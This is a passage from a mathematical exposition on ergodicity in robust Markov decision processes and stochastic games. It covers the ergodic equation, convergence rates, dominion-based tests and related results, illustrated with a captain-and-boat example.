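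Their simplest learner, whose regret grows like T^(2/3), also works in blocks. It keeps a set of average outcomes that it guesses are possible, and makes the choice with the best worst case over that set. When the average outcome over a block falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include that outcome.

Neither result gives a rate for quasicommunicating infra-MDPs played in one unbroken run. Episodes remove traps by restarting the system, and a bandit problem has no state to get trapped in.

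### The same power from every start

Having the same limit power from every state is a stronger condition than quasicommunication. Where the limits exist, this condition holds for every goal exactly when the only fixed points of T are the constant payoff functions. This is because, as shown earlier, the limit values for any goal form a fixed point, and the limit value for a fixed point v is v itself.

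When all fixed points are constant, we don't have to assume that the limits exist. Akian and colleagues prove that the following three statements are equivalent:

- The only fixed points of T are constants.
- For every goal u, there are a payoff function v and a number c with u + T(v) = v + c.
- For every goal u, the average payoff over n days converges, and its limit is the same from every state.

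The equation in the second statement is called the *ergodic equation*, and a system that meets these conditions is also called *ergodic*. The number c is the long-run average payoff per day, and v describes how much of an advantage each starting state gives.

For example, without the captain's anchor, the boat can no longer be wrecked. For the captain who wants to be at sea, the equation then has the solution c = 10/19, with v = 0 in harbour and v = 10/19 at sea. These are the same numbers that gave the earlier bound on the growth rate.

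A solution also shows how quickly the values converge. Let d be the difference between the largest and smallest entries of v. Applying the Shapley operator Ψ n times to v gives v + nc, and because Ψ preserves order, the n-day average is within d/n of c. The discounted value is within λd of c, where λ = 1 − γ. In the captain's case, the discounted value at γ = 0.99 is therefore within 0.0053 of the limit. Hochart adds that both sides have stationary strategies that are nearly optimal for all sufficiently long horizons, so neither has to keep track of past play, as a player must in the Big Match.

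### Why the ergodic equation has a solution

We can prove that the equation has a solution by looking at the discounted values as λ tends to 0. Let x be the discounted value for the goal u, let m be its smallest entry, and let h = (x − m)/λ. The usual equation for x then becomes

h = u − m + (1 − λ)T(h).

If h stays bounded along some sequence of λ tending to 0, then h and m converge along a subsequence. Their limits v and c satisfy the ergodic equation v = u − c + T(v).

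Otherwise, the largest entry D of h grows without bound. Dividing the equation by D gives

h/D = (u − m)/D + (1 − λ)T(h/D).

The first term on the right tends to 0 as λ tends to 0, so any limit point of h/D is a fixed point of T. Any such limit point has smallest entry 0 and largest entry 1, so it isn't constant. This case is therefore impossible if all fixed points of T are constant.

The proof allows any sets of actions, including infinite sets that aren't compact. Akian and colleagues assume only that there are finitely many states, that payments are bounded, and that one side sees the other's action before responding. All three hold in an infra-MDP with finitely many states, so if it is ergodic, it has a limit for every goal even if the agent has infinitely many actions. The crossing game and Vigeral's game don't contradict this, because each has two absorbing states, and any system with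 two absorbing states has a fixed point that isn't constant.

The equivalence can fail when payments are unbounded. In one of Hochart's games, each player controls one of two states and can make leaving it as unlikely as it likes, but the amount it pays grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Without the payments, each player could hold the system in its own state, so the map has nonconstant fixed points. The ergodic equation for the game with payments still has a solution, whatever state-dependent payoff is added.

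An agent can have the same long-run power from every starting state and still have little of it. If the environment can choose any state every day, the agent's long-run power is min u from every start. This system has no traps, but only because the agent's long-run power can't fall any lower.

### Testing for dependence on the start

Hochart also gives a test for ergodicity that doesn't require solving equations. A *dominion* of a player is a set of states in which that player can keep the system forever with probability 1, whatever the other player does. If the action sets are compact and the transition probabilities are continuous, a game is ergodic exactly when every dominion of one player overlaps every dominion of the other.

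If the agent has a dominion D and the environment has a separate one, the agent's long-run power depends on the starting state. An agent that wants to be in D can guarantee 1 from D but only 0 from the environment's dominion. Conversely, if a fixed point of T isn't constant, the states where it is largest form a dominion of the agent, and the states where it is smallest form a dominion of the environment.

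For the captain's original boat, the harbour is a dominion of the captain and the wreck is a dominion of the environment. Without the anchor, the environment can't keep the boat in harbour, because the captain can sail, and it can't keep the boat at sea, because heading back succeeds at least half the time. The environment's only dominion is then the whole system, so the players have no disjoint dominions.

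The test can fail if the action sets aren't compact. Suppose each day the agent must take a positive risk of falling from state A into an absorbing state B, but can make that risk as small as it likes. It can't stay at A with certainty, so A isn't a dominion. Yet an agent that wants to be at A has a limit value of 1 there and 0 at B. The fixed-point condition still gives the right answer, because the function that is 1 at A and 0 at B is a fixed point of T.

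If each side has finitely many actions, whether a game is ergodic depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Akian and colleagues show that deciding whether a game is ergodic takes polynomial time if the number of states is fixed, but is coNP-complete in general. A pair of disjoint dominions is easy to verify but may be hard to find.

Simpler conditions are often enough in practice. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) proves that the ergodic equation has a solution if every kernel the environment might use is weakly communicating and both sides' sets of choices are convex and compact. This result also covers s-rectangular sets. The equation also has a solution if the environment is the side that can move the system around, meaning that it faces a weakly communicating MDP whatever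 stationary policy the agent uses. In that case the sets need only be compact.

A kernel estimated from data may be weakly communicating while others close to it are not. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for several common kinds of uncertainty set, every kernel in the set is weakly communicating if the estimated kernel is and the set around it is small enough. The best guaranteed long-run average reward is then the same from every starting state, and some stationary policy attains it.
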